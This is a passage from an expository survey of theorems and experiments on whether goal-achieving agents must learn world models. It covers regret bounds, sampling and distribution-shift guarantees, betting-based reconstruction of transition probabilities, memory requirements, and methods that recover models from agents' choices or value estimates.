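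Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that a partially observed environment restarts after each episode, so that one can recreate the same history and query the agent again. They prove that an agent that is optimal on a sufficiently rich class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations, rather than the hidden states. Imperfect resets add only a small, bounded error.

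### Can one failure rate hold for every goal?

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that one failure rate for all goals is the wrong condition. They start from the "big-world" hypothesis, which holds that the world is too large for any agent to explore fully, so every agent will be good at some things and bad at others.

The impossibility result applies to deterministic agents whose action depends only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, at which its failure rate exceeds δ. The proof takes a goal at which the agent falls short and constructs a deeper goal that repeats it, with a return to the starting point each time. If the agent succeeds 95% as often as the best possible agent on one attempt, it succeeds at most 0.95³, or 86%, as often on three in a row, which breaks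 a bound of δ = 0.1. After 45 repetitions, it also breaks a bound of δ = 0.9.

This does not contradict Theorem 1, which fixes the depth n in advance. An agent that falls 0.1% short of the best on an errand can repeat it 105 times and stay within δ = 0.1. The impossibility result also doesn't cover agents with memory, which most sequential goals need. A robot told to clean the kitchen and then the living room has to know whether it has already done the kitchen. The calculation also assumes that an agent asked to do something 45 times will do it each time as it would if asked to do it once. Still, a fixed depth can be demanding. To stay within δ = 0.1 over fifty repetitions, an agent can fall short by only about 0.2% on each.

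Lu and colleagues replace the global condition with one that applies to a single transition. Their goals offer a choice between exactly r occurrences of the transition in m trials and exactly r + 1. An optimal agent switches between them when p = (r + 1)/(m + 1), so the thresholds are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. If the agent's failure rate on the goals for this one transition is at most δ, with δ below one half, the error in the estimate is at most

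(1 / (1 − 2δ)) × ( 1 / (2(m + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and fifty trials, this bound is about 0.044, compared with 0.07 from Theorem 1. The part containing δP(1 − P) does not shrink as the number of trials grows, so for the same P and δ, Theorem 1 gives the tighter bound after about 240 trials.

The agent can now perform badly elsewhere, and we can still learn something about the transitions it handles well, but it is hard to identify those transitions. The certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input. It computes the range of probabilities consistent with the agent's choices and certifies the transition if the true value is in that range. The estimate for a certified transition must be close to the true value because both lie in the same narrow range. So the algorithm mainly tests whether an agent's choices are consistent with a probability we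 already know. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements could supply the probability. They present the method as a way to audit an agent and leave certification from behaviour alone to future work.

They also prove that some outside check of this kind is necessary. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, we can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would be competent. For example, a robot that keeps heading for a blocked corridor would be acting sensibly if the corridor were open, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which model describes the real building. Theorem 1 rules out such false models by assuming competence. Without that assumption, we need other evidence about the environment.

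### New goals and new domains

Under both this theorem and the causal-model theorem, the agent must have a model, but the kinds of model differ. The transition function is enough for reaching new goals, because an agent can use it to plan for any of them, but Richens and colleagues show that it is not enough for adapting to new domains.

Suppose a button in a workshop controls a pump and a lamp. Pressing it turns both on 80% of the time and neither 20% of the time, and they always change in the same step. The current may reach the lamp through the pump, or the pump through the lamp. The transition function is the same in both cases, so an agent can be optimal at every goal involving the button, the pump and the lamp without knowing which is true. Removing the bulb stops the pump if its current comes through the lamp, but not otherwise. An agent that has to do well after this change must know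 the direction of the causal link, and no number of goals in the original workshop would have required it to learn that.

The transition function does contain some causal information, because it records the effects of the agent's own actions. If the agent could unscrew the bulb itself, the transition function would include the result, and an agent with enough goals would have to know it. Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge an agent needs to reach new goals. For training, this means that a wide range of tasks in one environment cannot replace changes to the environment, unless the agent's own actions can make the same changes.

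## What sampling from a training distribution guarantees

The theorems in the last two sections require success in every case of a large class, but training usually provides cases drawn at random from one distribution. Statistical learning theory is the study of when performance on a sample carries over to new cases, so we can use it to work out what such a sample guarantees.

### The basic bound

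Suppose we score a model on each case with a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (complete failure). The empirical loss is the average loss over the n cases in the sample, and we can measure it. The expected loss is the average over the whole distribution, with each case weighted by its probability. We want to know the expected loss but cannot measure it directly.

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, derives the standard bound from two assumptions: the sample is i.i.d., and new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. If training selects one model from M candidates, then with probability at least 95%,

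expected loss ≤ empirical loss + √( ln(20M) / 2n ).

With a million candidates and 10,000 cases, the last term is about 0.029, so a model with an empirical loss of 0.01 has an expected loss of at most 0.039. The formula includes M, the number of candidates, because a poor model can do well on a sample by luck. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by a single trial shot. If enough bad archers try out, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye.

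For modern neural networks, M is so large that bounds of this kind become useless. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that bounds based on everything a network could represent are often vacuous when it has far more parameters than training examples. Such networks can even fit random labels. We can avoid this problem by testing the finished model on fresh cases. There is then only one candidate, so 10,000 test cases bring the last term down to about 0.012, however large the network is.

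We can therefore certify a model's average performance fairly easily on a distribution that we can sample. But the bound applies only to the average, not to the regret in each case.

### What a sample can miss

A single draw misses an event of probability p with probability 1 − p, so m independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. If one errand in 10,000 crosses the river, the delivery robot trained on 10,000 random errands has about a 37% chance of never seeing the crossing. It would take about 30,000 errands to reduce that chance to 5%.

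The same formula applies to testing. A model that fails on one case in 10,000 has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 random test cases.

Covering a whole class of cases is harder. With ten yes/no variables, the local interventions in the causal-model theorem can be combined in about a million ways. If we draw a million combinations uniformly at random, we will miss about 37% of them. For a 95% chance of drawing every combination, we would need about 18 million draws. That is feasible in a simulator, but each additional variable multiplies the number of combinations by four, so twenty variables have about a trillion.

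### From average regret to regret in one case

A case with probability p and regret r contributes pr to the average regret. Regret is never negative, so other cases can't offset this contribution. If the average regret is e, r is therefore at most e/p.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 equally likely goals and has an average regret of 0.01. Its regret on any one goal can then be at most 0.01/0.001 = 10, which is no limit because proportional regret cannot exceed 1. The model could fail completely at ten goals and be perfect at the other 990. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.05 at every goal would require an average of 0.00005, 200 times lower.

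A low average regret limits how many goals can go badly. In this example, at most 20 goals can have a regret of 0.5 or more. But we can't tell from the average which goals those are, and the goal theorem of Richens and colleagues depends on particular ones, about 100,000 in the earlier example with 20 states. If training covered exactly those goals with equal probability, the average regret would have to be at most one in a million to guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.1 on each. Confirming an average that low by random sampling would take about three million test goals with no regret on any of them, so it would be easier to test all 100,000 goals directly.

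### When the distribution changes

The bound assumes that new cases come from the training distribution. Seldin's example of a violation is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter, where its accuracy may change dramatically.

We can still say something about a new distribution if it overlaps with the old one. For each case, divide its new probability by its training probability, and call the largest of these density ratios w. No case can contribute more than w times as much to the average loss as it did before, so

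loss under the new distribution ≤ w × loss under the training distribution.

Suppose a housing estate opens across the river, and river errands go from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The density ratio is 100 for river errands and just below 1 for all others. A robot that fails only at river errands had an average loss of 0.0001, so its loss can now be at most 100 times that, or 0.01, which is exactly its new loss. If the robot moves to a depot that handles only river errands, the ratio is 10,000 and the limit rises to 1. The limit of e/p on a single case comes from the same calculation, because putting all the probability on a case that had probability p gives a ratio of 1/p.

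Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove a matching result in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. A learner that fits its training examples perfectly needs roughly w times as many of them to reach a given accuracy under the new distribution as under the training distribution.

Density ratios become very large when several features change at once. Suppose each of ten independent features is present in 10% of training cases and 50% of new ones. The ratio for each feature is 5, but the ratio for a case with all ten is 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. The causal-model theorem requires competence under such combined shifts.

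If a new case had zero probability in training, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. Zhao proves that no learner can avoid this without further assumptions. Two problems can be identical on everything that can occur in training but have opposite answers in the new region. Their training data are the same, so any learner will give the same answers to both and be wrong on at least one.

Aaronson and colleagues say that their density-ratio result does not cover most of the cases people care about, because deployment can include inputs that never occurred in training. Importance weighting, a standard remedy for a change in inputs, counts each training example in proportion to its density ratio. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the work on this method assumes that the ratio is either bounded or known exactly.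 The method also needs at least some training examples to reweight.

### Unlimited data and the direction of causation

Even with unlimited data and a small density ratio, a model can still fail after a shift. Suppose a company has records of how its workers sleep and whether they suffer from stress:

| | Stressed | Not stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeps badly | 40% | 10% |
| Sleeps well | 10% | 40% |

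Exactly this table could arise if bad sleep causes stress or if stress causes bad sleep. In the first case, half of workers sleep badly, and 80% of them are stressed, compared with 20% of the rest. In the second, half of workers are stressed, and 80% of them sleep badly, compared with 20% of the rest.

A model is given data on how each worker sleeps and decides whether to offer counselling, which is worth +2 to a stressed worker and −1 to anyone else. If a fraction s of a group is stressed, counselling the group is worth an average of 3s − 1 per worker. The model therefore learns to counsel bad sleepers, 80% of whom are stressed (+1.4), but not good sleepers, 20% of whom are stressed (−0.4).

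The company then changes its shifts so that everyone sleeps well. If bad sleep was causing the stress, only 20% of workers are now stressed, and the model is right not to offer counselling. If stress was causing the bad sleep, 50% are still stressed, counselling is worth +0.5 per worker, and the model wrongly offers it to no one. A billion more records from before the change would only make the table's four percentages more precise, and those are the same in both cases.

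The density ratio here is at most 5, since stressed workers who sleep well go from 10% to at most 50% of the workforce. The bound on loss still holds but doesn't help. Sleep is an imperfect guide to stress, so even the best possible model loses 0.3 more per worker on the training distribution than it would if it knew exactly who was stressed. The bound allows this gap to rise to 1.5, and it does rise to 1 if stress is the cause.

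Richens and Everitt use an abstract version of this example to argue that adapting to new domains involves a hidden causal discovery problem. Extra assumptions about how the data arise can sometimes solve it, as can data from a changed environment, even without labels. For example, suppose another company cuts stress by reducing workloads, and we have only its sleep records. If its workers then sleep better, stress affects sleep.

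The obstacle is therefore that all the data come from one source that never changed, not that they were sampled at random. A random sample from many companies, some of which had changed their shifts, would show the direction of causation if the records identified those that had.

### Sampling tasks and environments

Developers often train on many tasks or simulated environments, which adds a second level of sampling. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, analyses a learner that draws tasks at random from a distribution, then draws examples of each task. The learner looks for a set of candidate solutions, such as a set of neural-network features, that works for all the training tasks. Baxter proves that if there are enough training tasks, the same set will probably work for new tasks from the same distribution.

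Training on related tasks also reduces the number of examples needed per task. That number grows in proportion to a + b/n, where a is the number needed if the right features are known, b measures how many possible feature sets there are, and n is the number of tasks. If a = 100 and b = 10,000, a single task needs on the order of 10,100 examples, whereas 100 tasks need about 200 each. In an experiment Baxter describes, a similarity measure learned from 400 Japanese characters worked on 2,600 new ones.

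For a guarantee about new tasks, the sample size is the number of tasks. If we test a finished model on 20 randomly drawn tasks, the last term in the basic bound is about 0.27, even with a million examples of each task. With 10,000 tasks it is 0.012.

The earlier calculations also apply to tasks. Training can miss a rare kind of task, and a model with a low average loss across tasks can still fail completely at some of them. Zhao describes a large model's pretraining data as a mixture of many sources. If deployment matches a source that made up 1% of the mixture, the density ratio is at most 100, so the loss can be up to 100 times the pretraining average. Zhao adds that the mixture is usually opaque, so it is hard to know which uses it covers.

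Training and test tasks also still need to overlap. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) gives theoretical guarantees for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but assumes that every test task could have occurred in pretraining. The paper studies other tasks only in simulations.

For the necessity theorems, randomly generated environments can therefore help a great deal if the generator varies the right things. A simulator that randomises the layout and friction of a room supports a guarantee about average performance in new rooms from the same simulator. That guarantee doesn't cover a change in gravity or limit the regret in the worst room. Distributionally robust training gives more weight to the worst environments, but as Zhao notes, it cannot protect a group absent from training.

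### What could carry a model beyond its samples

Models often succeed on inputs that could not have occurred in training, so something besides sampling must explain their success. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel is always red. It could learn the intended rule or one that gives the right answer when that pixel is red and the wrong answer otherwise. Both rules fit every training photo, yet nobody expects a yellow pixel to make the network confuse cats with dogs.

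Which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well. Aaronson and colleagues study a bias towards sparse rules, which depend on only a few features of the input. They prove that if the true rule and the learned rule are both sparse, a network that succeeds on the training distribution also succeeds on any new distribution that matches it on the features either rule uses. All other features can change arbitrarily, so if neither rule uses the top-left pixel, the network still succeeds when that pixel turns yellow. The guarantee doesn't cover a network that learned to use the pixel, because the new distribution no longer matches on a feature its rule uses.

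A model may also be able to recombine familiar parts. Suppose a pizzeria offers ten toppings, which makes 1,024 possible pizzas. If each topping adds a fixed amount to the price, there are only eleven numbers to learn, the base price and the amount for each topping. A learner that assumes prices add up can predict the price of a ten-topping pizza it has never seen, because it has seen every topping. It can do this even though the density ratio for that pizza may be infinite. But if the pizzeria discounts pizzas with many toppings, the prediction will be wrong, and the learner cannot discover this from pizzas with few toppings.

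Both examples work because the learner's bias matches a real structure that the old and new cases share. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence that this match matters in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They used data from several groups of subjects to predict how much money people would accept in place of a lottery. Within a group, flexible machine-learning methods usually did slightly better than standard economic formulas. To compare how well the methods transferred, they divided each method's error on a new group by the lowest error achievable there. The 5th to 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic formula, and 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a flexible method. The difference almost disappeared when all the groups had seen the same lotteries, so the formula's advantage seems to come from extrapolating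 better to unfamiliar lotteries.

An inductive bias can also be wrong. A model that assumes by default that bad sleep causes stress will do well after the company changes its shifts if the assumption is true and badly if it is false. The original records could not correct a false assumption.

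## Theorems that require only average success

An agent can have low average regret and still fail completely in rare cases, so a theorem that assumes only low average regret needs carefully chosen cases, and its conclusion will usually hold only on average too. Nayebi proves a series of such theorems, which cover both deterministic and randomized agents, as well as environments whose state the agent cannot fully see. All the proofs work by turning a prediction into a bet.

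### A prediction as a two-way bet

Suppose a robot calls a lift and must bet on whether it will come within a minute. If the lift comes 80% of the time, betting "yes" wins 80% of the time and betting "no" wins 20%. A robot that bets "no" with probability w wins 0.8 − 0.6w of the time. Its proportional regret is 0.6w/0.8, or 0.75w, so a robot that bets "no" one time in ten has a regret of 0.075.

The margin, m, is the distance between the probability and one half, which is 0.3 here. For any bet of this kind,

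regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If we know the regret and the margin, we can work out how often the agent bets wrongly. This is informative when the margin is wide but not when it is narrow:

| Chance that the lift comes | Regret of always betting wrongly | How often a robot with a regret of 0.05 or less can bet wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | always |
| 60% | 0.33 | 15% of the time |
| 80% | 0.75 | 6.7% of the time |
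| 99% | 0.99 | 5.1% of the time |

At 51%, a wrong bet costs almost nothing, so low regret does not show that the robot knows which outcome is more likely.

### Transition probabilities from average regret

For fully observed environments, Nayebi reuses the counting goals from the worst-case goal theorem. The robot turns left to bet that the sticky door will open at most k times in n pushes, and right to bet that it will open more often. The margin of the bet depends on k. Nayebi requires only that the average regret be at most δ̄, with all combinations of state, action, next state and threshold k equally likely, rather than bounding the regret at every threshold.

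An agent that chooses at random may have no clear switching point. The estimate therefore adds up the probability of turning right over all thresholds k, subtracts one half, and divides by the number of pushes n. If the door opens 30% of the time and the goal involves ten pushes, an optimal robot turns right at k = 0, 1 and 2, so the estimate is 2.5/10, or 0.25. The rounding error shrinks as the number of pushes grows.

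Nayebi proves that the average error of these estimates, over all transitions, is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + terms of order 1/n,

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), and γ is any margin between 0 and ½ that we choose. The first term comes from thresholds with a margin below γ, where the proof lets the agent do anything. These make up a smaller share of the thresholds as n grows. The second term comes from the other thresholds, where the betting formula limits how often the agent can choose wrongly. With γ = 0.1, a thousand pushes and an average regret of 0.01, the two terms add up to about 0.07.

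The bound does not get worse as the number of goals increases, because the condition and the conclusion are both averages. The agent can still be badly wrong about any one transition. Suppose the robot acts as if the door opens 30% of the time when it actually opens 50% of the time. With fifty pushes, it chooses wrongly at the ten thresholds from 15 to 24, and its average regret on the door's goals is about 0.16. In an environment with 2,000 transitions, this adds only 0.00008 to the overall average.

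Weighting every transition equally causes a further problem in large environments, because most transitions have a probability at or near zero. Suppose an environment has 20 states, and each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. A robot that turns left at every goal is right about the 19 next states that never occur. For the one that always occurs, it is wrong at 50 of the 51 thresholds. Its average regret is 0.049, yet the transition probabilities estimated from its choices are all zero. With 1,000 states, its average regret is about 0.001. Requiring an average regret of at most 0.01 would therefore rule out this robot in the small environment but not in the large one.

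These bets can also reveal only some kinds of knowledge. Suppose a lamp lights half the time, whether or not a robot presses a button. The lamp may ignore the button, or pressing the button may reverse what the lamp would otherwise have done. Both mechanisms give the same transition probabilities, so the best bets are the same. But if the robot presses the button and the lamp lights, the lamp would also have lit without the press under the first mechanism, and would have stayed dark under the second. Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of the transition function does not, in general, settle such counterfactual questions.

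### When fair bets are not enough

If the agent sees only part of the environment's state, Nayebi replaces transitions with predictions about what the agent will observe. A test specifies a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations, and the agent bets on whether the actions will lead to one of those observations. An example of a test is "press the button twice; the lift comes at least once." The agent reports its bet separately from its actions, so the bet does not affect the environment.

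An agent with low average regret on such bets must usually bet correctly on tests with wide margins, provided those tests are common enough. If a share q of the tests have a margin of at least γ, the average probability of a wrong bet on those tests is at most δ̄/(qc). With γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.01, this limit is 3% if half the tests have such margins and 75% if one test in fifty does. If only one in a hundred does, the formula gives no limit.

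However, an agent can bet correctly without knowing the probabilities. Suppose a lift either works or is broken for the whole day, and the robot cannot tell which by looking. In one building the lift works on 60% of days, and in another on 90%. Every press on a given day has the same result, so any prediction about future presses is certain, impossible, or equivalent to "the lift is working" or "the lift is broken". The best bet is always the same in both buildings. Nayebi uses a formal version of this example to prove that even perfect bets on every test need not reveal the probabilities.

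We can solve the problem by changing the stakes, so that the robot chooses between a prize if the lift comes and a lottery ticket that wins the same prize with probability λ. Suppose we offer ten lotteries, with λ = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An optimal robot prefers the bet on the lift to six of them in the first building and to nine in the second, so we estimate that the lift comes with probability 0.6 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

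With K evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi proves that the average squared error of the estimates is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.01, this limit rises to 0.15, so the method needs very low regret to be precise. With a single lottery at λ = ½, equivalent to a fair bet, the limit is 0.5 even for an agent with no regret.

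The method assumes nothing about how the environment changes over time, and Nayebi suggests it for advanced AI agents in open-ended settings. But it recovers only one probability at a time. Recovering a compact rule for updating all the probabilities after each observation also requires that the probabilities of a few core tests determine the rest by a linear rule, and that the evaluator can query the agent after several chosen histories. Nayebi expects this to hold only in restricted deployments that can be reset.

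### What memory must keep apart

The betting formula also leads to a theorem about memory. Suppose one robot saw an engineer repair the lift this morning, and another saw an "out of order" notice. Both now have the same view of the same corridor. The lift will come 90% of the time for the first robot and 10% for the second. If both robots have the same memory state, they must bet "yes" with the same probability, so any change that helps one hurts the other. Always betting "yes" gives regrets of 0 and 0.89, and tossing a coin gives 0.44 for both. Their average regret is 0.44 whatever probability they share.

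Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this calculation. The evaluation draws a pair of histories that end in the same observation, then a test. In some draws, called conflicts, the two histories require opposite bets with wide margins. If an agent's memory is the same for both histories in a conflict, the agent cannot avoid regret, so low average regret limits how often this can happen.

Suppose a tenth of the draws are conflicts like the one with the lift, and the agent's average regret is 0.01. Its memory can then be the same for both histories in at most 2.25% of all draws, so it must distinguish the histories in at least three quarters of the conflicts. If only 1% of the draws are conflicts, the lower bound on average regret for an agent that never distinguishes the histories is 0.0044. That is well below 0.01, so the bound does not rule out such an agent.

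Yamin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming near-optimal performance at every goal in every hidden environment. They tested it in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a junction with one arm leading up and one leading down. In one version, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The agent knows which arm it should reach but not which version it is in. Without memory, it cannot succeed more than 50% of the time. Averaged over eight training runs, an agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 75–88% for three agents with some form of memory.

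The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's internal activations which version it was in. When the agents first reached the junction, the classifier did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor distinguishes the versions. After the agents had tried an arm and come back, the classifier's accuracy was 97–100% for the agents with memory and still 50% for the memoryless agent. This agrees with the theorem, although the agents with memory were not near-optimal overall. The theorem does not explain why the memoryless agent's own performance was so far below 50%, which Yamin and colleagues attribute to contradictory training signals at the junction. They designed ForkWorld to contain the conflict that the theorem requires, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training environments contain such a conflict.

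### Different tests require different structure

These theorems require average success over an evaluation distribution, rather than success in every case, and the distribution must give substantial probability to informative tests. For fair bets, these must include tests in which "yes" is clearly the better bet and others in which "no" is. Without both, an agent can succeed by always giving the same answer, such as by always betting that a lift will work when it almost never breaks. The conclusions hold only for cases to which the distribution gives non-zero probability (its support). As Nayebi points out, no theorem can show that an agent must keep distinctions that its goals never test.

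Nayebi derives several consequences by changing the mix of tests.

If the tests fall into separate groups, such as navigation and battery management, low regret requires memory to keep the relevant distinctions for each group. The limit is weaker for rarer groups because their share of the tests is in the denominator, as in the earlier calculation for a single case. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but the result does not establish that memory has separate modules, since an agent could store information about navigation and battery management in the same activations.

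Suppose instead that the environment switches between regimes, such as normal operation and an emergency, and the same question has opposite answers in each. The agent's memory must then track the regime wherever the difference matters. Nayebi compares variables that track the regime to moods, which influence many kinds of behaviour at once, but does not claim that agents with them have feelings.

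The third consequence is that two agents facing the same tests must have the same memories, up to relabelling, if both have vanishing regret and neither stores any distinction that the tests don't require. Nayebi offers this as a possible reason why different neural networks, and networks and brains, often represent things in similar ways. The result depends on neither agent storing anything extra, because an agent that remembers its entire history could also have zero regret, and its memory would look nothing like that of a minimal agent. Low regret therefore cannot produce convergence without some further pressure towards simplicity.

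Yamin and colleagues also find that the structure depends on the tests. Their memory theorem shows that an agent's memory must distinguish certain environments, but not that we can recover the environments' dynamics from that memory. To show this, they add "probe goals", whose values equal the probabilities of particular next states or averages over them, and assume that the agent's memory is sufficient to predict those values.

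### Partial world models over a distribution of tasks

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the worst-case condition in another way, by allowing an agent to exceed its regret bound on a small fraction of tasks. The paper uses the psychological term affordance for a combination of state and action in which the action has its intended result, such as a robot arm picking up a red block that has nothing on top of it. An affordance is robust to a distribution of tasks if it fails in at most a small fraction of them, so picking up an uncovered block would qualify whether the robot is building a tower or clearing the table.

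Their theorem covers deterministic agents whose regret, measured as a difference, exceeds ζ on at most a fraction δ of the counting goals, where δ is below one half. From such an agent's choices, we can recover approximate transition probabilities for the afforded actions. The result is a partial world model, because the agent's policy need not contain information about other actions, such as pulling a block from the bottom of a tower. For ζ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a hundred trials, the formula bounds the chance that an estimate is off by more than 0.11 at about 3%.

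The theorem tolerates occasional wrong answers because Khetarpal and colleagues choose the switching point that disagrees with the fewest answers, whereas the worst-case procedure uses the first switch.

This works only if the wrong answers are scattered, and the theorem assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. That is a strong assumption, and it excludes the kind of error we would most want to detect, because an agent with a false belief fails systematically. The robot that acts as if the door opens 30% of the time gives ten wrong answers in a row, which moves the best-fitting switching point from 25 to 15. If failures were independent and each had a probability of 0.2, those ten answers would all be wrong about once in ten million cases.

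The theorem also requires all the tasks to share the same transition function and to include the counting goals. The paper's experiments test whether partial models are useful, not whether they are necessary. In one experiment, a language model predicted the results of moving three blocks on a table. When the model was restricted to moves it had listed as possible, a search found a rewarding state in fewer than three simulations on average over four runs. An unrestricted search found none in four simulations. The researchers obtained this partial model by prompting, not by recovering it from an agent's choices.

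### Tests that ordinary training leaves out

For all the structure in these theorems to be necessary, an evaluation distribution would have to contain:

- predictions with wide margins, some favouring each answer;
- the same prediction at many different stakes;
- pairs of histories that look alike now but call for opposite bets;
- enough of each, relative to the agent's average regret.

The theorists chose these tests because they are informative, but ordinary training tasks may include some of them by accident. A delivery robot that must decide each day whether to wait for an unreliable lift or take the stairs is making a bet. If the time or energy the stairs take varies widely, the robot faces that bet at many stakes. If it never changes, the robot only has to know whether the lift's reliability is above or below one threshold.

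Low regret in training also guarantees little if informative tests are rare. If counting goals make up 1% of a robot's training episodes, an average regret of 0.005 over all episodes still allows a regret of 0.5 on the counting goals, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Training a system to forecast comes closer to the theorems' conditions. Suppose a system must state a probability and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). If the true probability is p, stating f instead raises the average penalty by (f − p)². One such penalty therefore replaces a whole series of lotteries, and it gives the system a reason to get the probability itself right, not just which side of one half it is on. This incentive applies only to events that the training data cover, and it may not extend to the results of actions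 that the system never takes, which Nayebi's tests include.

We can also give an agent the informative tests after training, since the theorems do not depend on how it learned. Measuring an average requires far fewer tests than checking every case, but to calculate regret we must know the best achievable result, which we usually can only in a simulator. An agent that does well must have the structure, but one that does badly may either lack it or have a good model of the lift and never have learned what a bet is.

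## Experiments that extract world models from goal-trained agents

Trained agents rarely meet the conditions of the goal theorems, but we can still apply the reconstruction methods to them and compare the results with the true environment. Two groups have done this in simulators, one using only the agents' choices and the other using the agents' internal estimates of how good each action is. Both recovered fairly accurate models even though the agents did not meet the theorems' conditions, so we need to explain what made this possible.

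### A random environment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They gave each agent 500 to 10,000 steps of experience from a policy that picked actions at random. The agent estimated the transition probabilities from this experience and used them to plan for any given goal. Every agent therefore contained a world model by design, but the reconstruction procedure used only the agent's choices.

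Each goal was a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, the kind of goal Cifuentes later analysed. Every agent failed some goals completely at every depth, so the worst-case theorem guarantees nothing about these agents.

With goals like these, a small error is enough to cause almost complete failure. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time, but an agent models it as opening 33% of the time. Offered a choice between 36 openings in a row and 100 failures in a row, the agent chooses the openings, although the failures are about 2,000 times more likely. Its regret is 0.9995, even though neither option has any realistic chance of happening. The agent's switching point still gives an estimate of about 0.33, off by only 0.03.

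For each agent, Richens and colleagues found the greatest goal depth n at which average regret stayed at or below 0.04. The mean error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly as 1/√n, the same rate as in their worst-case bound. However, the agents that could handle deeper goals were the ones with more experience. The mean errors depend on both:

| Steps of experience | Queries up to depth 10 | Queries up to depth 50 | Queries up to depth 600 |
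|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 8,000 | 0.075 | 0.039 | 0.035 |

Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 makes little difference. Quadrupling the experience roughly halves the error in the last column, as expected for a frequency estimated from a random sample. Once the queries are deep enough, the remaining error seems to come mostly from the agent's own model.

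The experiment therefore shows that the reconstruction works on imperfect agents, including ones that violate the worst-case condition. It doesn't show that learning to achieve goals produces a world model, because these agents learned the transition probabilities directly and were never trained on goals.

### Recovering a model from value estimates

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) studied goal-trained agents that had no explicit model of the environment. These agents learn the value of an action in a given state and for a given goal, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy, with later rewards counting for less.

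The values at successive steps have to agree with each other. The value of an action should equal the average, over the possible next states, of the reward for arriving there plus the discounted value of being there:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g) ].

This is the Bellman equation, where Q is the value of action a in state s for goal g, P is the transition function, r is the reward, V is the value of a state under the agent's policy, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The sum runs over all next states s′. Q-learning, a standard training method, samples next states from the environment and adjusts Q until the two sides match. Letcher and colleagues use a method they call P-learning, which instead keeps Q fixed and adjusts a candidate P until the two sides match as closely as possible. It needs the agent's values, policy and reward function, but no samples from the environment.

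Suppose a robot takes a lift that may stop at any of three floors. For its first goal, arriving on floors 1, 2 and 3 is worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the robot's value for taking the lift is 0.5. That value fits a lift that always stops at floor 2, but also one that stops at floors 1 and 3 half the time each. For a second goal, the three floors are worth 0, 1 and 0, and the robot's value for taking the lift is 0. Only the second lift fits both values. Each goal adds an equation, and the unknowns are the probabilities of the possible next states. If there are too few goals to determine these probabilities, P-learning returns the solution closest to its starting guess.

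### Values and actions

An agent's values reveal far more about transition probabilities than its actions do. Its choices at immediate goals need not reveal any of these probabilities, but accurate values for the goal "be in state g at the next step", with a reward of 1 for success, are the transition probabilities. In an environment with 20 states, 20 such goals are enough, one for each state, while the worst-case proof uses about 100,000 either-or goals.

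The drawback is that assuming accurate values is much stronger than assuming good decisions. A robot that values the lift at 0.9 and the stairs at 0.2 makes the same choice as one that values them at 0.6 and 0.5. A robot only has to rank the best action first to act well, but the equations require the correct value for every action, including those it would never take. Letcher and colleagues' theorem therefore applies only to agents that predict their rewards accurately, not to all successful agents. It also doesn't apply to agents that learn a policy without learning values.

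*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) presents an earlier version of the idea. It rearranges the Bellman equation to show that a fully trained value function encodes a model of the environment, and discusses when the next state can be identified. According to Letcher and colleagues, the argument covers only a single goal and deterministic environments, and it assumes that states with similar values are close together. This is rarely true, since two places on opposite sides of a destination can be equally far from it.

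### How many goals are enough

The number of goals that guarantee a unique transition function depends on whether actions have certain results and on the form of the reward. These are the main sufficient conditions when the values are exact:

| States and reward | Each action has one certain result | Results depend on chance |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, almost any reward function | 1 goal | as many goals as states |
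| Finite, reward only for reaching the goal state | as many goals as states | as many goals as states |
| Continuous, reward falls off smoothly with distance | a large but finite number | all the goals in some region |
| Continuous, reward only within a fixed distance | goals covering the whole state space and a margin around it | the same |

The result in the second row holds for almost all policies. In the last two rows, the results for chance environments apply only to agents that follow the same policy whatever the goal, which excludes most goal-conditioned agents.

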